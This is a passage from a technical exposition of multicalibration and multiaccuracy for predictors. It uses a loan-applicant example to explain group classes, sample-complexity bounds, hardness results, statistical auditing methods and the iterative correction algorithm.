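The smallest classes are lists of protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex. The requirement is easy to check for these groups, but a predictor can meet it while ignoring all differences within each group, as predictor 4 does.

A lender can instead generate groups from the data by a rule. A conjunction picks out everyone who meets several conditions, such as renters under 30 with casual work and no previous loan. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them and 16 ways to set their values, which makes 77,520 groups. Each applicant belongs to 4,845 of them.

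Small decision trees are richer, because one tree can join several conjunctions into a single group. If each applicant answers four yes-or-no questions, and each question after the first depends on the earlier answers, the tree has up to 15 questions and 16 endpoints. With the same 20 attributes, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose the questions and mark each endpoint as inside or outside the group. At the extreme, the class contains every group that a polynomial-size circuit can recognize, which includes every group that anyone could efficiently identify from the data.

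Generated classes need not mention sensitive attributes, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count as a side benefit because giving some groups special treatment based on such attributes can be illegal. But a class can contain only groups that the data can distinguish. If a lender knows only that certain people belong to a community, even the richest class cannot single out the members who would repay.

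The choice can also reflect which errors do the most harm. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give the example of a self-driving car that must recognize obstructions. There may be too little data to avoid mistakes about leaves and plastic bags, but enough to pass every test about large obstructions. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 on such tests can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

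### Why the class cannot contain every group

Hu and colleagues note that if every possible test is allowed, the largest advantage equals the average absolute distance between p and p*. Passing all tests therefore means learning p*. The test with the largest advantage accepts people who had the outcome wherever the prediction is too low, and people who did not have it wherever the prediction is too high. Predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), is off by 0.1 in every cell. On this predictor, the test accepts 0.6 of real cases and 0.5 of simulated ones, so its advantage is also 0.1.

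A small sample cannot support that. Suppose a separate coin toss set each person's true probability to 0 or 1. The sample then reveals the true probabilities of the people in it, but nothing about anyone else's. For a person outside the sample, the predictor's expected error is 1/2, whatever probability it assigns.

How much data a family of tests requires also depends on what the learner already knows about p*. Hu and colleagues consider a population split into two halves, where the learner knows that p* is 0 for everyone in the first half and knows nothing about p* in the second. Tests confined to the first half require no data, because the learner can predict 0 there. An equally varied family of tests confined to the second half requires learning p* for everyone in it.

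### What a minimum group size does

Estimating an average to within α takes about 1/α² people. If a group makes up a share γ of the population, a random sample must therefore contain about 1/(α²γ) people. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a group that makes up 2% of the population, that means 400 group members, or 20,000 people in all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum share γ for every group in the class, so smaller groups get no guarantee of their own. Without this minimum, one tiny group could raise the number of samples without limit.

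The weighted form of multicalibration sets no explicit minimum group size, but its tolerance, which recent papers write as ε, has a similar effect. A group's weighted error cannot exceed the group's share of the population, so a tolerance of 0.05 places no limit on the calibration error in groups that make up 5% of the population or less. If the lender's 20 attributes are independent and each splits the applicants evenly, every conjunction of four covers 1/16 of them, or 6.25%. The average calibration gap in such a group could be as large as 0.8 with ε at 0.05, or 0.16 with ε at 0.01.

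### Searching the class is a learning problem

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' 2018 algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a score level where the predictions are wrong and corrects them. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴γ), regardless of the number of groups, but each search may have to check every group in the class. This is feasible for 77,520 conjunctions, but a single pass through the 2 × 10²⁴ decision trees would take nearly 70 million years at a billion trees per second.

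A faster search has to use some structure in the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding some rule correlated with the labels if the class contains one.

An algorithm can use a weak agnostic learner to build a multicalibrated predictor. It takes one score level and labels each person in it with half the difference between outcome and prediction, and everyone else with 0. At predictor 3's score of 0.7, the labels average +0.05 for A-steady applicants and −0.05 for B-steady ones. A rule that assigns 1 to members of A and −1 to everyone else has a correlation of 0.025 with these labels. The learner must then return some correlated rule, which doesn't have to be a group in the class. Shifting the predictions slightly in the direction of that rule brings them closer to p*. If no score level yields a rule for either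 these labels or their negatives, the predictor is multicalibrated.

The learner may return a weak rule, but it must detect very small correlations. The theorem requires it to succeed whenever a rule in the class has a correlation of α²λγ/2, where λ is the width of the score bins. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, this is 0.00005.

For the opposite direction, one can take any learning problem whose labels lie between −1 and 1, train a multicalibrated predictor of those labels, and use the sign of its predictions as the rule. If a group in the class is correlated with the labels, and neither predicting 1 for everyone nor predicting −1 for everyone is already good enough, then the labels in that group must average well away from 0. Calibration forces many predictions away from 0 too, and calibrated predictions far from 0 usually have the right sign. If the best correlation in the class is 0.2, α is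 0.005 and γ is 0.05, the proof guarantees a rule with a correlation of at least 0.03.

Agnostic learning is hard for rich classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a constant t > 0 such that no general algorithm for multicalibration can run in less than about |C|ᵗ steps, where |C| is the number of groups. For circuits, |C| is exponential in the circuit size. A multicalibrated predictor of moderate size still exists, but no general method finds it efficiently. Calibrated multiaccuracy has the same problem, because rounding a calibrated, multiaccurate predictor also gives a rule about as good as the best in the class.

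These are worst-case results, which allow p* to be arbitrarily complicated. If p* is simple enough to learn directly, a good estimate of it is multicalibrated on every class of large enough groups. Otherwise, practitioners can search a rich class with a method that often works but has no guarantee, such as a standard program for fitting decision trees. Finding no violation this way is weaker evidence than finding none in a complete search of a smaller class.

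### The 2018 sample bounds

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that about log|C|/(α²γ) samples are enough for multiaccuracy and about log|C|/(α^(11/2)γ^(3/2)) for multicalibration. For the 77,520 conjunctions, the natural logarithm is about 11.3. With α and γ both at 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bounds are about 11,300 samples for multiaccuracy and 113 million for multicalibration.

The bound for multicalibration is so much higher partly because corrections change the score levels. For multiaccuracy, the lender knows in advance which averages to estimate and can use one sample for all of them. For multicalibration, the later score levels depend on the data used for earlier corrections, so errors on those levels may look smaller in the sample than they are in the population.

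Drawing fresh data for every correction would be safe, but in a simple analysis it takes about log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶) samples. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy to reuse one sample, adding noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. Their algorithm submits its current estimate for a group and score level, and receives a new number only if that estimate is far off.

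### Where 1/ε³ comes from

Recent papers mostly use the weighted form of multicalibration, called expected calibration error (ECE), and take the largest error for any group. By this measure, the 2018 algorithm takes about 1/ε⁷ samples, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which leaves out logarithmic factors. Methods published from 2022 on reduced this to 1/ε⁴, using predictors that choose each score partly at random. The 2026 paper proved that about 1/ε³ samples are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. This holds if the number of groups may grow as some fixed power of 1/ε, however small.

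Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give the dependence on the number of groups as well. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices is

log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³,

where |G| is the number of groups. The formula comes from counting tests. Checking a fixed list of tests to within ε takes a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of the length of the list, divided by ε². A group's multicalibration error is a sum of absolute gaps, and one can write it as the largest result of adding the gaps with a plus or minus sign on each. About 1/ε scores are needed so that rounding to them adds no more than ε to the error. There are therefore 2^(1/ε) patterns of signs for each group, and the logarithm of the total number of tests is log|G| plus about 1/ε. Dividing by ε² gives the two terms.

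The second term can also be read as 1/ε² samples for each of 1/ε score levels. At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, that is 400 people at each of 20 levels, or 8,000 in total.

Ordinary calibration needs less data, because a predictor can give everyone the population average as their score, and estimating that average takes about 1/ε² samples. A fixed number of groups also takes about 1/ε² samples, since a predictor can use the average outcome in each cell that the groups create. The lender's five groups (everyone, A, B, steady workers and casual workers) create four cells, so about 4/ε² samples are enough, or 1,600 at a tolerance of 0.05.

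To prove that 1/ε³ can be necessary, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population in which such shortcuts fail. It has about 1/ε types of people, ordered by increasing true probability, and a hidden yes-or-no choice for each type shifts its probability by about ε. For any score v, a small collection of groups can approximate the split between types whose true probability is below v and the rest. Multicalibration on these groups therefore forces the predictions close enough to p* to reveal the hidden choices. Detecting a shift of ε takes about 1/ε² observations of each type, so about 1/ε³ are needed for all the types. The number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

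### A worked case

The table gives the first term, log|G|/ε², for several classes built from 20 yes-or-no attributes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second term, 1/ε³, does not depend on the class. It is 8,000 at a tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000,000 at 0.01.

| Group class | Natural logarithm of the number of groups | First term at ε = 0.05 | First term at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
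| Ten listed groups | 2.3 | 920 | 23,000 |
| Conjunctions of four attributes | 11.3 | 4,500 | 113,000 |
| Decision trees with four questions per person | at most 56 | 22,400 | 560,000 |
| Circuits of up to 1,000 gates | at most about 16,600 | 6.7 million | 166 million |
| Every possible set of records | 727,000 | 291 million | 7.3 billion |

For the conjunctions, the second term is nearly twice the first at a tolerance of 0.05 and nine times the first at 0.01, so the number of groups hardly affects the total. Doubling the attributes to 40 gives about 1.46 million conjunctions, 19 times as many, but raises the total by less than 3% at a tolerance of 0.01.

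Even the decision trees, which are too numerous to list, need fewer samples for the first term than for the second at 0.01. In the last row, the 20 attributes allow about a million different records, so 291 million samples is 277 for each one, roughly the number needed to estimate every record's outcome rate separately.

The tolerance has a larger effect. To keep the average calibration gap within 0.05 in groups that are each 1/16 of the population, the lender has to set ε to about 0.003, which makes the second term about 33 million.

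### Predictors that don't use chance

A randomized predictor draws each score from a distribution, so two applicants with identical records can receive different scores. Noarov and Roth point out that this complicates auditing and is ill-suited to a criterion that people use as a mark of trustworthiness. Before their paper, the best methods for building deterministic predictors, which always give the same record the same score, needed about 1/ε⁶ samples.

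Fixing a predictor's random choices in advance doesn't always preserve calibration. In Noarov and Roth's example, half the population shares one record and never has the outcome, and the other half shares another record and always has it. A randomized predictor gives the first half a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise. For the second half, it reverses these probabilities. The outcome rate is then 1/3 among people who score 1/3 and 2/3 among people who score 2/3. But if each record gets one of these scores permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

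If every record is rare, the effects of fixing the choices average out, and if a record is very common, the learner can estimate its outcome rate directly. The trouble comes from the many records in between. Noarov and Roth's algorithm computes a confidence interval for each record's outcome rate and allows only scores close to that interval, which leaves less randomness to fix for records that appear more often. The resulting deterministic predictor needs no more samples than a randomized one, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm still has to list the groups, and its running time is polynomial in their number.

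The same method works for any finite family A of outcome indistinguishability (OI) tests that take the prediction as an input, and it needs about log|A|/ε² samples. Sample-access OI with a modest number of tests therefore needs fewer samples than multicalibration, which corresponds to a number of tests exponential in 1/ε.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy is cheaper

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires calibration only over the whole population, and Lu and colleagues determined how much data this saves. Their rates, again up to logarithmic factors, are

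- log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) for randomized predictors
- log|G|/ε² + (log|G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) for deterministic ones.

Lu and colleagues proved matching lower bounds. The deterministic bound requires log|G| to be at least about log(1/ε). Randomized predictors have an advantage as long as log|G| is well below 1/ε. When log|G| reaches about 1/ε, the deterministic and randomized rates both equal the rate for multicalibration.

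The saving comes from using fewer score levels. The randomized method learns a detailed score, then randomly rounds it to one of the two nearest points on a coarse grid, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged and so preserve multiaccuracy. The method also spaces the grid so that the calibration errors from rounding nearly cancel between neighbouring points. With m levels, the remaining error is about 1/m² instead of 1/m, so about 1/ε^(1/2) levels are enough for error ε.

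A deterministic predictor can't round at random, and common records again prevent the learner from fixing the random choices in advance. Lu and colleagues instead sort most people into categories and replace the scores in each category with their average. Keeping the predictor multiaccurate requires about (log|G|/ε²)^(1/3) categories. The method their proof gives for finding these categories can take exponential time, whereas the randomized method is efficient.

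For the 77,520 conjunctions, the rates without constants or logarithmic factors are as follows.

| Criterion | Score levels at ε = 0.01 | Samples at ε = 0.05 | Samples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | 10 | 6,300 | 213,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | 48 | 11,100 | 596,000 |
| Multicalibration, either kind | 100 | 12,500 | 1,113,000 |

For a lender who wants fixed scores, calibrated multiaccuracy saves little data at a tolerance of 0.05 but nearly half the data at 0.01. The hidden constants could change these comparisons.

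### People who arrive one at a time

A forecaster may have to predict for people one at a time, learning each outcome before the next prediction, without assuming that they come from a fixed population. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total multicalibration error over T people must then grow about as fast as T^(2/3), which matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors. An average error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ people, as it does with a fixed population. Suppose the forecaster knows each true probability and rounds it to one of m scores. Rounding adds at most T/m to the total error, and chance adds about √(mT). With a million people and 100 scores, both amounts are 10,000. In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better by departing from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. If group membership may depend on the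 prediction, three groups are enough to prevent this: people whose prediction is well above, well below or close to the true probability. If membership depends only on a person's data, multicalibration for any fixed number of groups is no harder than ordinary calibration, apart from a constant factor, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. For groups of this kind, the lower bound uses a collection whose size grows as (log T)³.

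### Reaching the class only through an optimizer

The algorithms with the best rates list every group, which is impossible for large classes such as decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can use the class only through an optimizer. The learner gives each sampled person a positive or negative weight, and the optimizer returns the group that best separates the positive weights from the negative ones. This optimization, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is a form of agnostic learning, so the hardness results still apply to it.

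Okoroafor measures the size of a class by its VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of people that its groups can divide in every possible way. The class "income below t" is infinite if t can be any amount, but its dimension is 1, because any group that contains the richer of two people also contains the poorer. For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, so it is at most 16 for the conjunctions.

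A learner with an optimizer can reach a multicalibration error of ε with about d/ε³ samples, while earlier methods of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A learner that can list the groups, or a finite set of groups that approximates them all, needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. If d is 100 and ε is 0.01, the first learner needs about 100 million samples and the second about 2 million. Okoroafor proved that learners that make polynomially many calls to the optimizer need d/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, when d is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε.

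The proof shifts the true probabilities of about d/ε types of people slightly up or down, without revealing the shifts to the learner. A few groups in the class would reveal them, but the class also contains exponentially many random groups. Whatever weights the learner submits, some random group scores at least as well as the revealing ones, and the optimizer returns that group. The learner therefore has to discover the shifts from samples, and each shift takes about 1/ε² samples. This argument concerns classes that the learner can't inspect, so it doesn't show that any class with a known description is hard.

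Okoroafor's algorithm makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the optimizer. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁴ calls, so the method is efficient in theory but not yet practical at that tolerance.

Swap multicalibration, in which the worst group can differ from score to score, requires about d/ε³ samples in the worst case, even with unlimited computing. But the swap error of a finished predictor is easier to compute. If the predictor uses m scores, 2m calls to the optimizer are enough, with one call at each score for overestimates and one for underestimates.

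Measuring the ordinary error requires finding the one group that is worst for all the scores together, which means trying every pattern of signs. With m scores, that takes 2ᵐ calls to the optimizer, about a million for 20 scores and 10³⁰ for 100. Okoroafor proved that even approximating the error closely is NP-hard for some classes whose optimizer is very fast. The proof encodes the problem of dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible. Each member of the network has one score, whose sign shows which side the member is on. For such classes, training a multicalibrated predictor can be easier than measuring the error of an existing one. A cruder estimate, within a factor of √m and an additional error of ε, takes fewer than 4m calls.

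## Measuring how far a predictor fails

If the groups are few enough to list, anyone with labelled records can measure a predictor's errors in each group by counting. They still have to decide how to combine these errors into one number and how much of that number to attribute to chance.

### An audit in order

Suppose an auditor checks predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), on the lender's five groups: everyone, A, B, steady workers and casual workers.

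1. The auditor obtains records with known outcomes that nobody used to train or correct the predictor, since errors look too small on the data that shaped it. Here there are 1,000 applicants, 250 of each of the four kinds.
2. Before looking at the outcomes, the auditor fixes the groups and score levels. A slice is the set of people in one group who share a score. Five groups and two scores give eight slices with anyone in them.
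3. In each slice, the auditor subtracts the average prediction from the outcome rate. Of the 250 applicants from A with a score of 0.7, 200 repay, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.
4. The auditor divides each gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. If 0.7 were the right probability for all 250, this would be √(0.7 × 0.3/250), or 0.029. The gap is about 3.5 standard errors.
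5. The auditor raises the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 2.0 standard errors with one slice and 2.7 with eight. Predictor 3 fails.
6. The auditor reports the worst gap or a weighted total.

The fifth step matters more as the class grows. The 77,520 conjunctions of four attributes would give 155,040 slices at two scores, and at a threshold of 2.0 even p* would fail on more than 7,000 of them. At the corrected threshold of 5.1, a slice needs about 550 people for a gap of 0.1 at a score of 0.7 to count as a failure, compared with about 160 people when there are eight slices and the corrected threshold is lower.

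These thresholds assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) drops that assumption for a related problem, testing whether a model performs well enough on every group above a minimum size. The auditor can choose cases based on earlier results. The procedure tests a single claim about all the groups, so it doesn't have to identify the worst one.

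### Regression instead of a list

For classes too large to list, Kim and colleagues turn the audit into a regression. The auditor computes each person's residual, p(x) − y, and trains a standard model to predict it from the person's data. The model's output, h(x), is positive where the predictor seems too high and negative where it seems too low. The predictor passes if the average of h(x)(p(x) − y) over the population is at most α. The auditor should estimate this average on fresh records. Kim and colleagues used decision trees and ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights.

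For predictor 1, a regression on group membership gives an h of about 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, and the average of h times the residual is 0.01. If the auditor rescales h to 1 and −1, that average becomes 0.1. A tolerance therefore means little until the auditor fixes the scale of h. Ye and Li point out that violations can be arbitrarily large without a limit on the size of the test functions.

This checks multiaccuracy. To check multicalibration, the auditor can add the prediction to the regression's inputs, so that a tree can split on both group and prediction. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique in a correction method that runs on hundreds of models at Meta.

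The choice of regression can determine whether we detect a predictor's errors. Predictor 3's residuals average 0 in group A, in group B, at the score 0.7 and at the score 0.3, so a linear regression on group and score detects no errors, however much data we use. A tree that splits on group and then on score detects them, but a program that requires the first split to improve the fit may stop before reaching them.

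### Choosing the error measure

A gap can count in full wherever it occurs, or in proportion to the number of people it affects. Dwork and colleagues chose the first, relative error, so that a score of 0.7 means about 70% in every slice that is not too small. They reject weighting each slice's gap by its share of the population because a worthless predictor could then pass. For example, if a predictor gives each person one of 1/α scores at random, each score goes to about a fraction α of the population, so no weighted gap can be much above α, whatever the outcomes are.

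That objection applies to a limit on each slice separately, but not to the summed error (ECE) or the swap error, which add up the weighted gaps over all scores. The table compares these measures for three predictors, with everyone, A and B as the groups. The random predictor uses 20 equally likely scores, from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05.

| Predictor | Worst slice, relative | Worst slice, weighted | Summed | Swap |
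|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 3: (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Predictor 5: (0.65, 0.25, 0.65, 0.25) | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Random scores | 0.475 | 0.024 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Random scores rank best of the three by the weighted worst slice. The summed measure shows how badly they fail, but it gives predictors 3 and 5 the same error. Predictor 5 has a larger swap error than predictor 3 because its worst group changes with the score, from A at 0.65 to B at 0.25.

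Relative error suits users who rely on single scores within a group, while the summed measure suits those who care about a group's total error. The swap measure needs more data than the summed one. For a class of VC dimension d and a predictor with m scores, Okoroafor proved that about (d + m)/ε² samples are enough to estimate the summed error to within ε, and about md/ε² for the swap error. With d = 16, m = 20 and ε = 0.05, these bounds are 14,400 and 128,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

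### Bin width

Many predictors give almost everyone a different score, so the auditor has to group scores into bins. Suppose 600 people have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. One predictor is perfectly calibrated, and the other is 0.1 too low for scores from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1 too high from 0.3 to 0.4, and keeps alternating like this up to 0.8. The table gives the summed error an auditor would measure on average over the whole population.

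| Bin width | People per bin | Perfect predictor | Flawed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Wide bins hide the flaw because the errors cancel inside each bin. With narrow bins, the flaw is hard to distinguish from noise, since the average of ten outcomes is rarely close to even a correct probability. A width of 0.1 works here only because it matches the pattern of the errors, which an auditor would not know beforehand.

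Bins with equal numbers of people can also separate people with tied scores. If a calibration method gives many people exactly the same score, the boundary between two bins may divide them by their order in the file. If people who had the outcome come first in the file, one bin gets too many of them and the next too few, even if the score is right. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes a problem with ties in an earlier version of that work, on deepfake detectors. The earlier version had found statistically significant calibration gaps between subgroups, but with a corrected estimator, every confidence interval included zero.

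### Measuring without bins

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins by using the Kuiper statistic. The auditor sorts a group's members by score and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the size of the group. The statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. It equals the largest total error over any interval of scores.

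For predictor 3 on the 500 applicants in A, the total falls to −0.05 over the casual workers, who repay less often than predicted, and returns to 0 over the steady ones. The statistic is 0.05. The noise level σ is the standard deviation that the final total would have if every prediction were right:

σ = √(Σ p(x)(1 − p(x)))/n,

where n is the number of people in the group. Here σ is 0.0205, so the statistic is 2.4σ. A perfectly calibrated predictor averages about 1.6σ, so this is weaker evidence than the 3.5 standard errors from the single slice. The Kuiper statistic pays for searching every interval, but it needs no choice of bins.

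To combine groups, Guy and colleagues divide each group's statistic by its own σ, take the largest result and multiply it by the σ of the whole population. They tested this on a model that predicts which Californian households own a tablet computer. They formed up to 1,000 groups by repeatedly picking a characteristic at random and keeping the households on one side of its median. After a standard recalibration of the whole population, the combined measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the division by σ, it rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would have produced about 0.2 in the groups responsible for those figures, so the undivided measure largely reflected noise in tiny groups.

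Dividing by σ gives less weight to errors in small groups, even when their predictions really are bad. If scores are distributed the same way in the group and the population, a group with 2% of the population has a σ about seven times as large as the population's, so an error of the same size counts about a seventh as much. Guy and colleagues accept this, reasoning that users usually fix large problems before small ones.

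Tax and colleagues recommend distinguishing the size of an error from the strength of the evidence for it. An error of 0.05 may be 20σ in one data set and 2σ in another, where it could easily be due to chance.

### Distance to multicalibration

Another way to measure failure is by how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, a 2026 conference paper by Derhake, Devic and colleagues, requires two properties of such a measure. The measure should reflect the size of that change, and an auditor should be able to estimate it from a finite sample. The paper formalizes the first property as a requirement that if no small change can improve a predictor, the predictor is already as good as possible. It formalizes the second as a requirement that a small change in p* never causes a large change in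 the measure.

The main example has three equally common types of people, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + t. One group contains the first two types, and the other contains the last two. The predictor predicts 0.5 for everyone.

One natural candidate lacks the first property. For each group, take the smallest average change that would calibrate the predictor on that group alone, and weight it by the group's size. The measure is the largest of these weighted changes. If t is 0.1, the predictor is already calibrated on the first group, and changing its score to 0.55 would calibrate it on the second, so the measure is only 0.03. But calibrating on each group separately gives the middle type two different scores, and the only predictor calibrated on both groups is p*, which is 0.33 away on average.

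The other candidate is the average distance to the nearest predictor that is multicalibrated on all the groups. It has the first property but lacks the second. If t is exactly 0, the constant 0.5 is multicalibrated and its distance is 0, but if t is even slightly above 0, only p* is multicalibrated and its distance jumps to more than 0.3. Distinguishing a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.801 takes hundreds of thousands of outcomes, and t can be smaller still, so no fixed sample size is enough.

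Derhake and colleagues propose to smooth out these jumps by taking the largest distance that arbitrarily small changes to the true probabilities can produce. They prove that, if the groups cover the population, the result equals the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group and every intersection of groups. In the example, the middle type is an intersection, so its score must be 0.2, and the smoothed distance is 0.3 even when t is 0.

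The new measure has both properties and is practical for a few groups of reasonable size. The lender's five groups divide the applicants into only four parts, but k groups can create about 2ᵏ parts. In the worst case, the number of samples an auditor needs to tell a distance of 0 from one of 0.5 then grows exponentially with k.

Multiaccuracy has a similar gap between errors and distance. Derhake and colleagues construct cases where every group's average prediction is nearly right, but making the worst average error six times smaller requires changing the predictions by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of groups.

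### Training a distinguisher

Outcome indistinguishability suggests an audit that doesn't need groups or bins. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, the auditor copies each held-out record and replaces the real outcome with one drawn from the predictor's probabilities. A classifier is trained on part of this data to tell real records from simulated ones. The auditor then uses the rest to measure how often the classifier rates a simulated record as more likely to be simulated than a real one. A rate of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart.

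The test rejects the predictor if this rate exceeds 0.5 by more than a chosen tolerance plus a margin for sampling error. The auditor can also report the smallest tolerance at which the predictor would pass. A poor classifier doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it may miss real differences. In simulations with a correct predictor and a 5% significance level, the test rejected it 3.6% to 5.4% of the time.

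The same paper applies the test to models that recognize handwritten digits. A random forest and a boosted-tree model both classified 95% of the images correctly, but the forest's probabilities were much further from the real pattern of outcomes. Its smallest passing tolerance was 0.12, compared with 0.014 for the boosted trees. These tolerances are lower confidence bounds, so a small one may also mean that the test's classifier was too weak to find the differences.

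### Audits without complete labels

Sometimes an auditor doesn't know each person's outcome. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that certain kinds of partial information are enough. Suppose the lender has a sample of people who repaid, a separate sample of applicants with unknown outcomes, and the overall repayment rate π. If c(x) is 1 for people in a given slice and 0 for everyone else, the slice's weighted error is

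E[c(x)(y − p(x))] = π · E[c(x) | y = 1] − E[c(x)p(x)].

Calculating the first term on the right requires data only on the people who repaid, and calculating the second requires no outcomes. For predictor 3, applicants from A with a score of 0.7 make up 40% of those who repaid and 25% of all applicants. With π at 0.5, the error is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.025, the same as with full labels.

The result depends heavily on π. If the lender believed π was 0.55, the formula would give 0.045. Futami and Ishida assume that the auditor knows π or has estimated it beforehand.

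Two samples without individual outcomes can also be enough, if the auditor knows the repayment rate in each and the rates differ. People who repaid must have the same mix of characteristics in both samples, and so must people who defaulted. The auditor can then solve two equations for the slice's share of the people who repaid and its share of those who defaulted. Solving them involves dividing by the difference between the repayment rates, which is 0.4 if the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The closer the rates are, the more this division magnifies sampling error.

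Futami and Ishida prove that, for the version with a sample of people who repaid, the estimation error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups times the number of bins. In their experiments on real data, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels.

### What a passed audit shows

A pass means the auditor found no violation above the tolerance in the groups tested, with the data available. In the eight-slice audit, a slice of 50 people with a score of 0.5 would fail only if its gap exceeded 0.19, so a predictor that was wrong by 0.15 there would usually pass. Reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected in each slice shows this limit.

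When the auditor is a regression, Kim and colleagues define passing the audit relative to that learning algorithm. Ye and Li similarly caution that if a predictor is corrected until an auditor finds nothing more to correct, it is multicalibrated over some class of functions, but that class may be smaller than the one formed by combining the auditor's rules.

The same limits apply when an apparent violation disappears after a correction. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* used data from only 70 people, too few to detect gaps of the size that remained after the correction. The corrected audit therefore puts an upper bound on the differences between subgroups but does not show that there are none.

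## Correcting a predictor that fails

An audit that finds a violation identifies a set of people whose predictions are wrong on average and the size of the error. The basic correction algorithms shift those people's predictions by that amount and then check again. They can build a predictor from scratch or post-process a finished one, which means correcting its outputs without retraining it.

### The basic loop

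Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use nearly the same loop for both criteria. In the version below, T is the set of people whose predictions the algorithm checks and, if necessary, shifts.

```
set p(x) = 0.5 for everyone
repeat:
    for each group S in C:
        multiaccuracy:     T = S
        multicalibration:  T = members of S at one score level
                           (try each level in turn, skipping tiny ones)
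        gap = outcome rate in T - average prediction in T
        if |gap| > α:
            add gap to p(x) for everyone in T
            replace predictions below 0 with 0, and above 1 with 1
until a full pass finds no gap above α
```

The loop stops only when the predictor passes. The multicalibration version then replaces the predictions in each bin with their average, which adds at most the bin width λ to the tolerance.

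It is less obvious that the loop must stop, because correcting one group can spoil another. The proof tracks the mean squared distance between p and p*. Suppose the gap on T is δ. For a member x of T, the correction lowers the squared distance by

(p*(x) − p(x))² − (p*(x) − p(x) − δ)² = 2δ(p*(x) − p(x)) − δ².

The average of p*(x) − p(x) over T is δ, so the distance falls by an average of 2δ² − δ² = δ² within T. Predictions outside T don't change, so if T makes up a share s of the population, the overall distance falls by sδ². Moving predictions back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to p*.

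If the predictor starts at 0.5 for everyone, the initial distance is at most 1/4. In the multiaccuracy loop, T is a whole group, so s is at least γ, the minimum group size. Each correction therefore lowers the distance by more than α²γ, so there can be at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections. In the multicalibration loop, T may be as small as a fraction αλ of a group, so a correction may lower the distance by only α³λγ. If λ equals α, there can be at most 1/(4α⁴γ) corrections. Real algorithms have to estimate the gaps, which makes the constants larger but leaves the orders, 1/(α²γ) and 1/(α⁴γ), unchanged.

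For the loan applicants, let C contain five groups: everyone, A, B, steady workers and casual workers. Let α be 0.05. The true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4).

| Correction | Gap | Predictions afterwards | Mean squared distance to p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| Steady workers | +0.2 | (0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.03 |
| Casual workers | −0.2 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.01 |
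| A at score 0.7 | +0.1 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.0075 |
| A at score 0.3 | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.005 |
| B at score 0.7 | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.0025 |
| B at score 0.3 | +0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | 0 |

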